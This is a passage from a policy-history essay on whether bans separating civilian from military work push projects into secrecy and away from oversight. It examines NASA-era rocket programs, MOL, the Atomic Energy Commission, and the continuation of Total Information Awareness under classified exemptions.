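Wilson then tried to limit the rivalry. In November 1956 he gave the Air Force responsibility for all missiles with a range of more than 200 miles. The Army kept working on Jupiter in case Thor failed, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Chrysler SM-78/PGM-19A Jupiter Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile*, although it would not be allowed to use the missile. In the summer of 1957 Wilson ordered a three-member committee to merge the two missiles into one, and Time expected the merger to happen that October.

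Sputnik led the government to keep both the Thor and Jupiter missiles. On October 10, six days after the Soviet launch, Eisenhower approved rapid development of both. At the same meeting he asked what difference it made whether the Army or the Air Force ran the test firings. Later that autumn, Time reported that a committee of senior officials had cleared both missiles for production.

A civilian firewall cannot have caused this duplication, because both programs were military and NASA did not yet exist. But Wilson's 200-mile limit resembled a firewall, since it barred one organization from a type of weapon and assigned it to another. It also moved work, as Jupiter entered service as an Air Force missile, in Italy by 1961 and in Turkey in 1962. The move did not make Jupiter more secret or harder to supervise. Both services answered to the same defense secretary, and the press followed their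 contest closely.

### Vanguard and Explorer 1

The choice of the first American satellite better supports people who blame civilian rules, because wanting the program to look civilian did cause some duplication. In 1954 von Braun's team and the Office of Naval Research proposed launching a small scientific satellite on existing rockets. On May 20, 1955 the National Security Council approved the scientific satellite that some officials hoped would open the way for spy satellites.

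A Pentagon committee then compared proposals from the services and chose the Navy's Vanguard. According to Day's *Invitation to Struggle*, a chapter of NASA's documentary history, the committee rejected the Army's rocket partly because of its obvious military ties. Vanguard was also a military project, but its design came from a research program and had no direct connection to a weapon. The Navy had to build it almost from scratch, while the Army's rocket was already well advanced.

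Accounts of the decision differ, and appearance may have mattered less than it seems. The aviator Charles Lindbergh, who wrote the foreword to a detailed history of Vanguard, had heard that the Navy had better instruments and that the budget would not cover two projects. He thought rivalry between the services and lingering hostility to von Braun's team for its wartime work strongly influenced the decision. In June 1956 a White House aide recorded a secondhand report that the Army could have a satellite ready by January 1957 for an extra $2 million to $5 million. The source of the report attributed the duplicate project to American envy of the German engineers. Vanguard's estimated cost rose from $15 million to $20 million at first to about ten times as much by late 1957.

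The White House had meanwhile forbidden the Army to develop satellites. Von Braun's team asked the White House to reconsider in the spring of 1956, but it refused that summer. In November Ernst Stuhlinger, one of von Braun's closest colleagues, wrote to the physicist James Van Allen about instruments that an Army rocket could carry. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology ran for the Army, then began to build the satellite that became Explorer 1. Day describes this work as clandestine and forbidden.

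This is the clearest example in early American rocketry of a ban pushing work into hiding, but it reverses the usual pattern because the ban applied to a military organization and the hidden work was a scientific satellite. The White House also lost oversight, since it could not supervise a project it believed it had stopped. The engineers could hide the work because it was small and used people and equipment they already had. A weapons program that needed its own budget would have been much harder to hide from the officials who had banned it.

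The Army received permission to launch on November 8, 1957, after Sputnik. On December 6 Vanguard blew up on its launch pad on national television. The Army's forbidden preparations probably helped it put Explorer 1 in orbit on January 31, 1958, only 84 days after it got permission.

### The Army's rocket teams move to NASA

Eisenhower at first wanted to keep all American space programs in the Pentagon because he thought a separate civilian agency would duplicate work. After he changed his mind, NASA needed people who could build satellites and large rockets, and it took most of them from the Army.

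| Date | What the Army transferred to NASA |
|---|---|
| December 1958 | JPL, the Explorer satellites and the Redstone rocket program |
| November 1959 | The Saturn rocket program |
| March to July 1960 | Von Braun's development division in Alabama, with thousands of staff |

The Army did not object much to losing JPL, since it could still benefit from the laboratory's research. It resisted giving up von Braun's division, which brought in a large budget, and negotiated a gradual transfer. Saturn nearly went to the Air Force instead. In September 1959 the defense secretary planned to give the Air Force all military rocket development, but officials then accepted that the armed forces did not need such a large rocket.

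These transfers are the opposite of displacement, because a civilian program absorbed military capacity and the Army lost its space program. In June 1959 von Braun's team had presented Project Horizon, a study of a Moon base that the Army might use for weapons. The team went on to develop the rockets for NASA's Moon landings. The Air Force produced its own plan for a military Moon base in April 1960, so the transfer did not end military interest in the idea, but neither service built one. NASA may have had little to do with that, since the White House had already shown little interest in such plans.

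The transfers reduced duplication among the services but increased it between NASA and the Pentagon. Both NASA and the Air Force could now develop their own large rockets. Day thinks the government gave this duplication little thought at the time, and that it shaped relations between the two for years.

One of the first results was a wasted NASA rocket stage, a duplication that cost $16 million. At a meeting in December 1958, NASA engineers described Vega, an upper stage they planned to use on the Air Force's Atlas missile. The Air Force representatives did not mention that they were considering a similar stage, Agena B, for spy satellites and other payloads. NASA signed contracts for Vega in March and May 1959. The Air Force authorized formal development of Agena B that spring without telling NASA. NASA gradually heard about it and canceled Vega in December 1959.

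Secrecy caused this duplication, and the division of space work between two agencies made it possible. The liaison committee required by the Space Act could not compare two projects when one agency hid its own. Outside oversight worked, but late. The government's auditors investigated and put most of the blame on the Air Force. In September 1960 NASA and the Pentagon replaced the committee with a new coordinating board.

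### Dyna-Soar

On October 10, 1957, the day Eisenhower approved both Thor and Jupiter, the Air Force combined three studies of piloted spacecraft into a project called Dyna-Soar. The project was to build a glider that a rocket would launch into space and a pilot would fly back to a runway. Over the next few years the Air Force proposed using the glider to take reconnaissance photographs, drop nuclear bombs and destroy satellites.

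Dyna-Soar predated NASA, so the Space Act did not create it, but NASA's arrival made it harder to justify. In August 1958 Eisenhower gave NASA the job of human spaceflight, although the Air Force kept Dyna-Soar. Day argues that the two strongest reasons for sending people into space were science and national prestige, and that both now belonged to the civilian program. The Air Force had to find a military reason, and uncrewed satellites could do many of the jobs it suggested for less money.

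Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, disliked paying twice for the same thing. In November 1962 he proposed merging the office that ran Gemini, NASA's two-person spacecraft, with an Air Force office and moving it to the Pentagon. NASA refused because it needed Gemini to prepare for the Moon landings, and McNamara settled for a joint planning board. In March 1963 a NASA official warned him that using a spacecraft jointly might conflict with the Space Act, because NASA was not supposed to take part in weapons development. McNamara was scornful and said he would change the law if he had to.

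McNamara was trying to bring the two programs together. When the law came up, he treated it as a nuisance that Congress could remove. If the firewall had been driving military work into separate programs, we would expect officials to have been looking for ways around NASA instead.

In February 1963 McNamara told Congress that Dyna-Soar would cost between $800 million and $1 billion, including money already spent, and asked what the country would have at the end of it. Carl Berger's official program history, reprinted in Outzen's *The DORIAN Files Revealed* (2015), shows that NASA defended Dyna-Soar as useful research. McNamara canceled it anyway on December 10, 1963. Gemini could do much of the same work, and the Air Force had never settled on a convincing mission for Dyna-Soar. Day adds that a piloted nuclear bomber in orbit had become politically unattractive after the Cuban missile crisis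 and the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests.

### The Manned Orbiting Laboratory

McNamara announced a replacement the same day. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) would carry two military astronauts in a small station and bring them home in a modified Gemini capsule. NASA strongly influenced the design. McNamara's research director had preferred a four-person space station costing an estimated $983 million. NASA had not yet decided whether it wanted its own station and did not want the Pentagon to be responsible for one, so it suggested a simpler laboratory at $593 million. McNamara chose the simpler laboratory.

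In public, MOL was an experiment to test whether people could do useful military work in space. President Johnson approved full development on August 25, 1965, saying it would bring "new knowledge about what man is able to do in space". By then, its main purpose was to photograph the Soviet Union and other targets with a very powerful camera, in a secret part of the project called DORIAN. Day gives the planned resolution as four inches. Even the National Reconnaissance Office's *MOL Program Background* (1969), a classified internal summary, mentions the photographic mission only in separate secret footnotes.

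The Air Force therefore managed the MOL spacecraft openly, while the NRO ran the camera work in secret. This made MOL hard to hide. Vice President Humphrey complained in 1968 that it could not fly without the television newsman Walter Cronkite looking over everyone's shoulder.

The Space Act made the Pentagon the natural home for MOL, but the Air Force had wanted its own crewed spacecraft before the Act existed. In February 1966 General Bernard Schriever, the program's director, came close to saying that the Act caused MOL. A congressman had asked him why NASA could not do everything that the Air Force planned, and he replied that the Act gave military uses of space to the Pentagon and that MOL was definitely one of these. But he was explaining an existing program to people who were not allowed to know its purpose, and the law gave him a safe answer. The internal papers from 1963 are better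 evidence of why MOL began. They discuss costs, rockets, what astronauts might be able to do and how to use Gemini after Dyna-Soar.

#### What Congress could ask

Schriever was testifying to the House space committee, which wanted to know whether MOL duplicated NASA's work. The committee's chairman, George Miller, had told two Air Force officers that he did not want to know MOL's mission. He and the secretary of the Air Force agreed to limit the hearings to seven subjects, including the rocket, the schedule and the tracking stations. When another member asked about MOL's ultimate purpose, Miller said there was no need to ask "if you have confidence in the U.S. military". He later told a reporter that he saw no major duplication.

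The Senate hearing was more hostile, but its main subject was where MOL would be launched. Florida's politicians and newspapers were angry that the Air Force planned to build a launch pad in California when it had already spent about $150 million on facilities at Cape Kennedy. The Pentagon said that MOL needed a polar orbit, which was safer to reach from California. Senator Spessard Holland of Florida repeatedly asked why it needed that orbit. The Pentagon's research director would not give the real reason, which would have revealed MOL's photographic mission.

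The Air Force briefed a few people about the camera, including the chairman of the Senate space committee and senior staff on both committees. Most members could see what MOL cost and where it would launch from, but they could not judge whether it was worth having or whether another program could do the job. Secrecy caused much of this loss of oversight, but Miller's decision not to ask also contributed. Congress still controlled the money, and in August 1966 it added $50 million to the $150 million Johnson requested.

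#### Why Nixon canceled it

MOL's estimated cost rose from $1.5 billion in 1965 to about $3.1 billion in 1969, and its first crewed flight slipped from late 1969 to mid-1972. The NRO's internal summary attributes at least half of the delay and extra cost to budgets that were too small. The Space Review quotes John McLucas, who headed the NRO when MOL was canceled, as saying that MOL "was always one year and one billion dollars from being ready".

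By 1969 the Vietnam War was putting heavy pressure on the defense budget. MOL was also competing for money with HEXAGON, an uncrewed CIA reconnaissance satellite. According to The Space Review, the head of the CIA asked President Nixon to reverse a decision to cancel HEXAGON, arguing that it was vital and MOL was not. Nixon's budget director, Robert Mayo, also wanted to end MOL and keep HEXAGON. The National Reconnaissance Office estimated at the time that each crewed MOL launch would cost $130 million to $140 million, and each launch of an uncrewed version about half that.

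On May 17 the secretary of defense, the secretary of the Air Force and MOL's deputy director argued for MOL at the White House. Nixon sided with Mayo, and the Pentagon announced the cancellation on June 10, 1969, before any crew had flown. Berger's history puts the final cost at $1.54 billion, including payments to end contracts. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Index, Declassified Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) Records* gives $1.56 billion.

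A budget office with access to the secret mission had stopped one of the Pentagon's largest projects. Oversight inside the executive branch therefore worked much better than oversight by Congress, although the project ran for more than five years and cost over a billion dollars before it was stopped. Erickson (1997), in *The Evolution of the NASA-DoD Relationship from Sputnik to the Lunar Landing*, finds that Dyna-Soar and MOL were both cancelled partly because they seemed to duplicate NASA's abilities, but NASA did not push for either cancellation.

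The Air Force never got another crewed spacecraft program of its own after MOL, and eight of the MOL astronauts moved to NASA. The demand for photographs that had helped drive MOL persisted, and uncrewed satellites met it, but the demand for military astronauts faded once officials had to pay for them. NASA probably hastened this decline by successfully taking over the scientific and prestige missions, though better uncrewed cameras might have had the same effect without NASA.

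### The Pentagon's own communications satellites

The ownership of a civilian communications satellite network gave the Pentagon a reason to build a separate one. In 1962 Congress passed a law creating Comsat, a private company that would represent the United States in a worldwide satellite network. The law did not bar military traffic. Congress expected government agencies to use the network but allowed them to have a separate system if they had unique needs or the national interest required one.

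The Pentagon had wanted its own satellites before Comsat existed, but it canceled an ambitious Army-led project called Advent in 1962 after delays and rising costs. It then discussed using Comsat's satellites. McNamara ended the talks in July 1964 and chose a separate military system. A month later the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, the international organization that would own the civilian network.

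Foreign ownership was one obstacle, because the Pentagon wanted secure links that it controlled in a crisis, and other governments had reasons not to want American military equipment on satellites they partly owned. Cost and technical requirements also mattered, so it is unclear whether a purely American civilian network would have kept the military's business. Advent came first, so at least part of the military system should be counted as something the military would have built anyway. Still, among these programs, this is the strongest evidence that a system's civilian and international character encouraged a separate military one, even without a legal ban.

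The duplication was deliberate and public. The first defense communications satellites went up in June 1966. Earlier that year, Johnson had named the satellites among the payloads that would still fly from Cape Kennedy, in a letter to a Florida newspaper editor who was angry about MOL. Members of Congress knew what the second system was for, so they could debate its cost. The Pentagon later leased civilian satellite circuits for some of its routine traffic.

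## The Atomic Energy Commission: nuclear weapons inside a civilian agency

In 1946, twelve years before it kept weapons work out of NASA, Congress put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of both nuclear weapons and the peaceful uses of the atom. The Commission shows what can happen when civilian and weapons work are not kept apart. A few members of Congress had far more power over its weapons program than legislators later had over the early NRO. But the Commission hid harm that its work did to people, and pressure from the Air Force helped push it into opening a weapons laboratory that its chairman and its main scientific adviser had opposed.

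### The fight over who would control the atom

The Army built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. In October 1945, the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which the department had written and which would have created a powerful postwar commission under strong military influence. The Nuclear Museum reports that the vast majority of the project's scientists opposed the bill. At Oak Ridge, where the project had enriched uranium, many scientists objected to continued military control and wanted to exchange research freely again, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant there.

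President Truman supported the bill at first, but the White House came to dislike it because it would have severely limited his power to remove the people in charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of how Congress supervised the atomic program. Truman privately withdrew his support soon after a House committee approved the bill in November. He changed his mind partly to keep atomic energy under the president's control, which is a different aim from keeping it away from generals.

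Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it too weak on security. Time reported that one of the last arguments in McMahon's committee was over whether the commissioners should be civilians or military officers. Congress passed an amended version the following July, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

### What the law gave the Commission and the military

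The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a commission of five members, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and almost every plant able to make it in quantity. It could design and build weapons only with the president's express consent, given at least once a year. Nobody else, including other federal agencies, could make or acquire a nuclear weapon without authorization. This ban did not cover weapons research, so the armed services could still lawfully study bombs.

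The services also had a formal role inside the agency. A military officer had to run its weapons division, and a Military Liaison Committee from the War and Navy Departments could insist on being consulted about anything it considered military, from designing bombs to storing them. The services could not overrule the Commission, but the committee could appeal a decision to the secretary of either department, who could take the matter to the president.

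Some officers wanted the armed services to design, produce and keep the weapons themselves. General Kenneth Nichols, a member of the liaison committee, made this case to legislators in March 1949, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history. The Pentagon was also keeping the Commission out of military planning. Later that year Defense Secretary Louis Johnson refused to let the Commission, which controlled how bombs were made, help decide how many the country needed, arguing that it was the "producer" and the military was the "consumer".

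### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The same law created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the Commission. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". During the war, the Army had hidden the bomb project's money in the budgets of other agencies, and only four committee chairmen had approved it on behalf of Congress.

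The Joint Committee averaged about 20 staff, whereas most congressional committees in 1946 were limited to four professionals and six clerks. Its powers also grew over time. From 1951 the Commission had to give the committee 30 days to review any plan to share secret atomic data with another country, so members had time to block it. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department, like the Commission, to keep the committee informed of its atomic work. The committee also wrote the annual bills that authorized Commission programs, and its members settled any differences between the House and Senate versions.

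John McCone, who as head of the CIA complained that he knew nothing about the NRO's budget, had earlier been subject to this kind of supervision himself as chairman of the Commission. When Eisenhower chose him for that post, the Joint Committee agreed to his confirmation only after he assured it that he shared its view of how to run the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, he later supported the committee's programs even when this meant opposing the president's budget policy.

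### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and the US Air Force soon collected radioactive dust from the explosion. By mid-September, most of the American officials who knew about the dust were convinced it came from a Soviet test. The Commission wanted to tell the Joint Committee, but Truman decided to wait. He told McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, on September 22. Other members were hurriedly briefed the next morning, minutes before the public announcement, when about 300 people already knew. The duty to keep the committee informed applied to the Commission and did not stop the president from withholding news this important.

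Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than a bomb that only splits heavy ones. Teller telephoned Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to ask what he could do. Teller later recalled that Oppenheimer answered, "Keep your shirt on."

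Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of civilian scientists and engineers that Congress had created to advise the Commission. At the end of October 1949, all eight members present advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that the existing design would work, and making its tritium would take reactor capacity away from plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected on moral grounds. Six warned that the weapon could become a tool of genocide, and the other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing in any light. Three of the five commissioners also opposed the program.

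Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at the University of California in Berkeley, lobbied for the hydrogen bomb so eagerly that David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, described him and his allies as "drooling at the prospect". McMahon and the Pentagon also pressed Truman to go ahead. Truman ordered development on January 31, 1950.

The threat of a rival military program does not explain this decision. The Commission had a legal duty to make the weapons the president wanted, so its advisers' objections could not stop the work once Truman had decided. A firewall would have given the advisers a legal reason to refuse, although Truman could then have asked Congress to let the Pentagon build the bomb.

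### How the Commission came to open Livermore

Teller was dissatisfied with the pace at Los Alamos and wanted a second laboratory to compete with it. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, were the leading opponents. The advisory committee discussed the idea in December 1951, but Oppenheimer did not mention it in his summary of the meeting, according to the *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

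When Teller failed to persuade the Commission, he took his campaign to the Joint Committee and the Pentagon. One ally was David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, who wanted faster work on the hydrogen bomb (*The Second Weapons Lab*, Physics and History, 2020). According to *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998), published in Livermore's own magazine, Science & Technology Review, the Commission's resistance began to break down after the Air Force endorsed a second laboratory in late 1951. By late March 1952 Teller had so many supporters that the Commission concluded it would have to build one.

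Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, agrees that the Commission gave way to intense pressure from Teller and his Air Force allies, but argues that this is only half of the explanation, because Lawrence had made it much cheaper and easier for the Commission to agree. In 1950 Lawrence had chosen a disused naval air station at Livermore, 40 miles from Berkeley, for a giant particle accelerator meant to make bomb materials. The accelerator never ran without trouble, and the Commission later abandoned it, but the site remained useful. Young physicists from Berkeley had used it to prepare instruments for a nuclear test in the Pacific in May 1951, which they measured successfully.

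In December 1951 Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, asked Lawrence about putting a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence sent Herbert York, a physicist who had helped lead the measuring team, to ask Teller and the idea's other supporters for their views. York planned a small branch of the Radiation Laboratory that would mostly help Los Alamos with tests. Dean and Oppenheimer later testified that the existing site and the experienced young staff had helped change their minds.

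On May 27, 1952, the commissioners voted to ask the University of California to do the work. Livermore opened in September with 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000. Science & Technology Review (2002) reports that its first nuclear test, in March 1953, was so weak that it left more than half of the tower holding the device standing. But by 1954 the laboratory had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, and it later designed the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile.

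#### Would the Air Force have built its own laboratory?

According to some accounts, the Air Force was ready to set up a second laboratory itself if the Commission refused. If so, the Commission, a civilian agency, took on the military work at Livermore partly to avoid losing it to a separate program. Hacker describes Air Force pressure but no such plan, so it is unclear how far the idea had gone or how seriously the commissioners took it.

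The law made the threat believable but limited. The Air Force could lawfully have paid scientists to study hydrogen bombs. But it would have needed fissionable material owned by the Commission to build and test one, and only the president could order the Commission to hand over enough for a weapon. An Air Force laboratory might have depended on the Commission for years unless Truman took the Air Force's side. He had already overruled the Commission's advisers on the hydrogen bomb, so the commissioners had reason to worry that he would.

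Even the weaker version of the story shows that letting a civilian agency do weapons work does not remove the military's reasons for wanting its own program. No rule barred the Atomic Energy Commission from weapons work, but the Air Force still wanted a second laboratory because it thought the commission was too slow, as Charyk later thought NASA was with weather satellites.

But the Commission could respond to the pressure by doing the work itself, which a firewall would have prohibited. With a firewall, the Air Force would have been more likely to go ahead alone, as the displacement argument predicts. The Commission avoided this, but its civilian program became more military than its leaders had intended. The formula for unoverseen work treats M, the civilian program's own military work, as fixed, but the Livermore case suggests that M can grow when the armed forces have powerful allies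 and a credible alternative.

### How well did the Joint Committee oversee the weapons?

The Joint Committee knew far more about nuclear weapons than most legislators knew about spy satellites in the 1960s, and it had the power to act on that knowledge. But its members mostly wanted more weapons and more reactors, which shows that legislators who can stop a program may prefer to enlarge it. One scholar whom the Congressional Research Service quotes reports that the committee has been credited with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. That probably overstates its role, since Truman had other advisers, but it shows which way the committee was pushing.

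The committee also became very close to the people it supervised. Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. Senator Stuart Symington joined in 1971 and was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's nuclear submarine program, had over the committee.

Symington had joined the Joint Committee because he could not get information about nuclear weapons anywhere else. After 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee, he did not know how many the military had or where it kept them. The Joint Committee drew some of its power from keeping secrets from other members of Congress. In 1949 Lilienthal had told the Speaker of the House that the committee was failing to keep Congress informed. In 1974 both houses passed a bill requiring the committee's members to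 report to their own chambers every year, according to a file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

Some senators wanted less openness than the Commission did. When the Commission published a detailed unclassified report on its work in January 1949, Senator Tom Connally demanded to know why the Commission had to go "blah, blah all over the country about these bombs". Senator Millard Tydings objected to a photograph of a model of a planned research accelerator. He also complained that the report had called a 420-foot tower the tallest structure on Long Island, which he considered useful military information. McMahon, by contrast, suggested studying whether to publish the number of bombs, but Truman ruled that out.

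The committee did not always hear bad news quickly either. On February 7, 1949, staff at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago found that a bottle containing 289 grams of uranium was missing from a vault. The Commission told McMahon 79 days later. These stories come from the Commission's official history. Its main author, Richard Hewlett, was the agency's chief historian, and The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Duncan 1969* cautions that Commission officials could ask for changes to his work. The stories still deserve some trust, because Hewlett and the officials had little reason to add embarrassing details.

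### Radiation experiments and fallout

The worst failures involved people the nuclear program exposed to radiation. In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate. The committee reviewed large numbers of newly released documents and published its final report in 1995.

Doctors working for the Manhattan Project began injecting hospital patients with plutonium in April 1945 to learn how long it stayed in the body. They and their successors injected 18 people, the last in July 1947, more than six months after the Commission took over. The advisory committee concluded that, with one exception, the records suggest nobody told the patients they were taking part in research that could not help them. In April 1947 a Commission official instructed staff to keep secret any documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public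 opinion or result in legal suits", which protected the agency's reputation but did nothing for national security.

The Commission did write rules on consent later that year, but the advisory committee found little sign that the Commission told many researchers about them. The Commission also joined the Air Force in a secret experiment in December 1949, when its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air. The Air Force wanted to improve its methods for finding Soviet plutonium plants. People living near Hanford did not learn about the release until 1986.

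Fallout from weapons tests was harder to hide. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as scientists had predicted. It spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and the crew's illness made the accident known around the world. In 1957 the Joint Committee held long public hearings on fallout, where scientists openly disagreed about the danger. The hearings were valuable oversight, but the Commission had been testing weapons in Nevada since 1951, and much of the fallout had already reached the public.

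The Joint Committee had a legal right to ask about all of these activities, but this was of limited use because its members did not know what to ask for. Most of them also cared more about building up the program than about finding the people it had harmed.

The military would not necessarily have treated people better. The plutonium injections began under the Army. From 1960 to 1971, the Defense Department helped fund a project in Cincinnati in which doctors gave cancer patients whole-body radiation, partly to learn how radiation would affect soldiers. This evidence suggests that a large share of harmful work escaped oversight in both the Commission and the military. A firewall that moved such work from the Commission to the Pentagon might have made little difference to the patients.

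### The Commission as promoter and regulator

The Commission had to make weapons and encourage nuclear power while also protecting people from both. This arrangement left a gap in protection for uranium miners. Congress let the Commission license uranium ore only after it was mined, and set health standards for fissionable and byproduct materials. The Commission maintained that it had no authority over safety in privately run mines, although it was the main buyer of their ore and knew about the danger from radioactive gas. The 1995 committee found that at least several hundred miners had died of lung cancer caused by their exposure. It thought the government could have required better ventilation.

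The conflict became more visible after 1954, when Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors. The Commission was now promoting an industry whose safety it also regulated. By the early 1970s critics argued that no agency could do both jobs honestly, and some members of the Joint Committee had begun to doubt the committee's commitment to nuclear power. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

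In the fall of 1974, President Ford signed a law abolishing the Commission. Its safety work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its research and weapons work went to another civilian agency. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977 and divided its responsibilities among other committees. Later that year the weapons laboratories became part of the new Department of Energy, which now also runs an AI program.

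Congress decided that the agency promoting nuclear power should not also judge its safety. It left nuclear weapons in civilian hands, and the Department of Energy still designs and builds them.

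## Total Information Awareness: a canceled program continued in secret

In September 2003 Congress banned spending on Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon research program for finding terrorists by searching huge numbers of public and private records. Parts of the program soon resumed under new names at an office inside the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. This is stronger evidence that a ban can push security work into secrecy than anything in the history of NASA or the Atomic Energy Commission, because a contractor wrote at the time that it was continuing its old work for a new sponsor. But the ban differed from a civilian firewall because TIA was a military program, so no civilian agency had to give up military work, and because Congress itself wrote the exception that let the work move.

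### What TIA tried to build

John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, believed that terrorists preparing an attack would leave traces in ordinary records. They would have to buy airline tickets, apply for visas, rent cars and move money, and he thought software might detect the pattern. In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, opened an Information Awareness Office and put Poindexter in charge.

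The office managed 16 research projects with a combined 2003 budget of $137.5 million, according to *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a March 2003 briefing for legislators by the Congressional Research Service. Some projects translated foreign languages or simulated terrorist attacks. Others searched large databases for hidden links between people, or tried to recognize people from a distance by their faces or the way they walked. Only $10 million was for TIA in the narrow sense, a prototype that would combine the other tools into one system.

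DARPA planned to hand the finished prototype to intelligence and law enforcement agencies rather than run the system itself. In the meantime, it tested parts of the system with an Army intelligence command. Some tests used invented data, including a simulated world of 2 million people. Poindexter said the real data in the tests was foreign, according to CSO's *The Short Life, Public Execution and (Secret) Resurrection of Total Information Awareness* (2004). But the Congressional Research Service reported that the Army site also used information about Americans that intelligence agencies could already lawfully hold.

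The finished system might have searched the medical, travel and credit card records of almost everyone in the country. Because terrorists are rare, even a small error rate would put many innocent people under suspicion. David Jensen, one of Poindexter's researchers, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result". Poindexter was also a poor choice to reassure Congress, because a court had convicted him of lying to it about the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran. The conviction was later overturned.

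The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) faulted DARPA for never assessing how the technology would affect privacy. DARPA considered planning for privacy in real use to be someone else's job. The report did not conclude that anyone had violated privacy rules.

Congress first tried to limit the program. In February 2003 it required a detailed report within 90 days, or the program would lose its funding, and barred the use of TIA against Americans in the United States without its specific approval. That summer a DARPA contractor's website listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat among the events people might bet on in a market for predicting political violence. Poindexter resigned two weeks after two senators complained about the market, though he said he had already planned to leave.

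The House wanted to keep the February rule, which would have let DARPA continue the research. CBS News' *Pentagon Terror Spy Lab Closed* recounts that the Senate voted to end the funding and its negotiators prevailed. Congress could therefore realistically have left the research in a public agency and restricted only its use.

### How section 8131 worked

The compromise became section 8131 of the defense appropriations act for 2004. The text appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003).

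Subsection (a) begins by forbidding the government to commit money from "this or any other Act" to TIA, so the Pentagon could not pay for the program from a different budget law.

Subsection (c) defines the program to include the individual components that DARPA had developed and "any successor program", no matter which part of the federal government funded it. On its own, this definition would have covered a project that changed only its name and sponsor.

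Subsection (a) then exempts a program called "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which the act describes only in its classified annex. Its money came from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the shared and mostly secret budget of the intelligence agencies. Because the description was classified, outsiders could not tell how much of the successor clause still applied.

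Subsection (b) let agencies use the exempt money to deploy the tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". This protected citizens inside the United States, but not citizens abroad or foreigners living in the country. The limits applied to "deployment or implementation" and not to research, so an agency could lawfully develop a tool that it could not lawfully use at home.

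In a statement accompanying the section, the negotiators ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately but let it keep four less controversial projects, on war games, disease outbreaks and translation. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported that DARPA had requested $51.2 million for the four projects in 2004, out of about $169 million for the whole office. About 30 percent of the planned spending could therefore stay at DARPA in public view. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the other 70 percent ended and how much moved elsewhere.

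The people who negotiated the exception knew that work would move. Ted Stevens, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the agreement shifted the program out of DARPA without eliminating it. A senior Senate aide told CBS News that some of the software would go to agencies that gathered foreign intelligence. Senator Daniel Inouye defended the arrangement, saying the surviving programs had all the usual intelligence safeguards for citizens' civil liberties, according to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003).

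The exception was also visible to the public. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) celebrated the end of TIA but pointed out that the bill also authorized a separate, classified program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in *Total/Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA)* that the exception might cover two projects, the link-finding research and a program called Genoa II. Later reporting found that work from both had survived. The House passed the bill by 407 votes to 15 and the Senate by 95 to 0.

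The agencies that took over the work therefore had Congress's permission, whatever individual members understood when they voted. Congress also chose the secrecy, since it could have paid for the surviving tools in the open part of the defense budget, as it did for the four projects that stayed at DARPA, and kept the same limits on their use.

### Basketball and Topsail

Five months after the vote, the Associated Press reported that intelligence offices had taken over some of Poindexter's projects, citing congressional, federal and research officials (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*). These included some of the 18 projects on finding links between people and events, which were among the most disputed parts of the program. Congressional officials would not say which projects had moved and which had ended.

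The names came out two years later, when National Journal (2006) obtained internal documents. The documents showed that two of TIA's most important parts had gone to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office that funded research for all the intelligence agencies. ARDA had its own website, and some of the university research it funded was unclassified. But its budget was secret, the official directory of government offices did not list it, and it worked from the NSA's guarded headquarters in Maryland.

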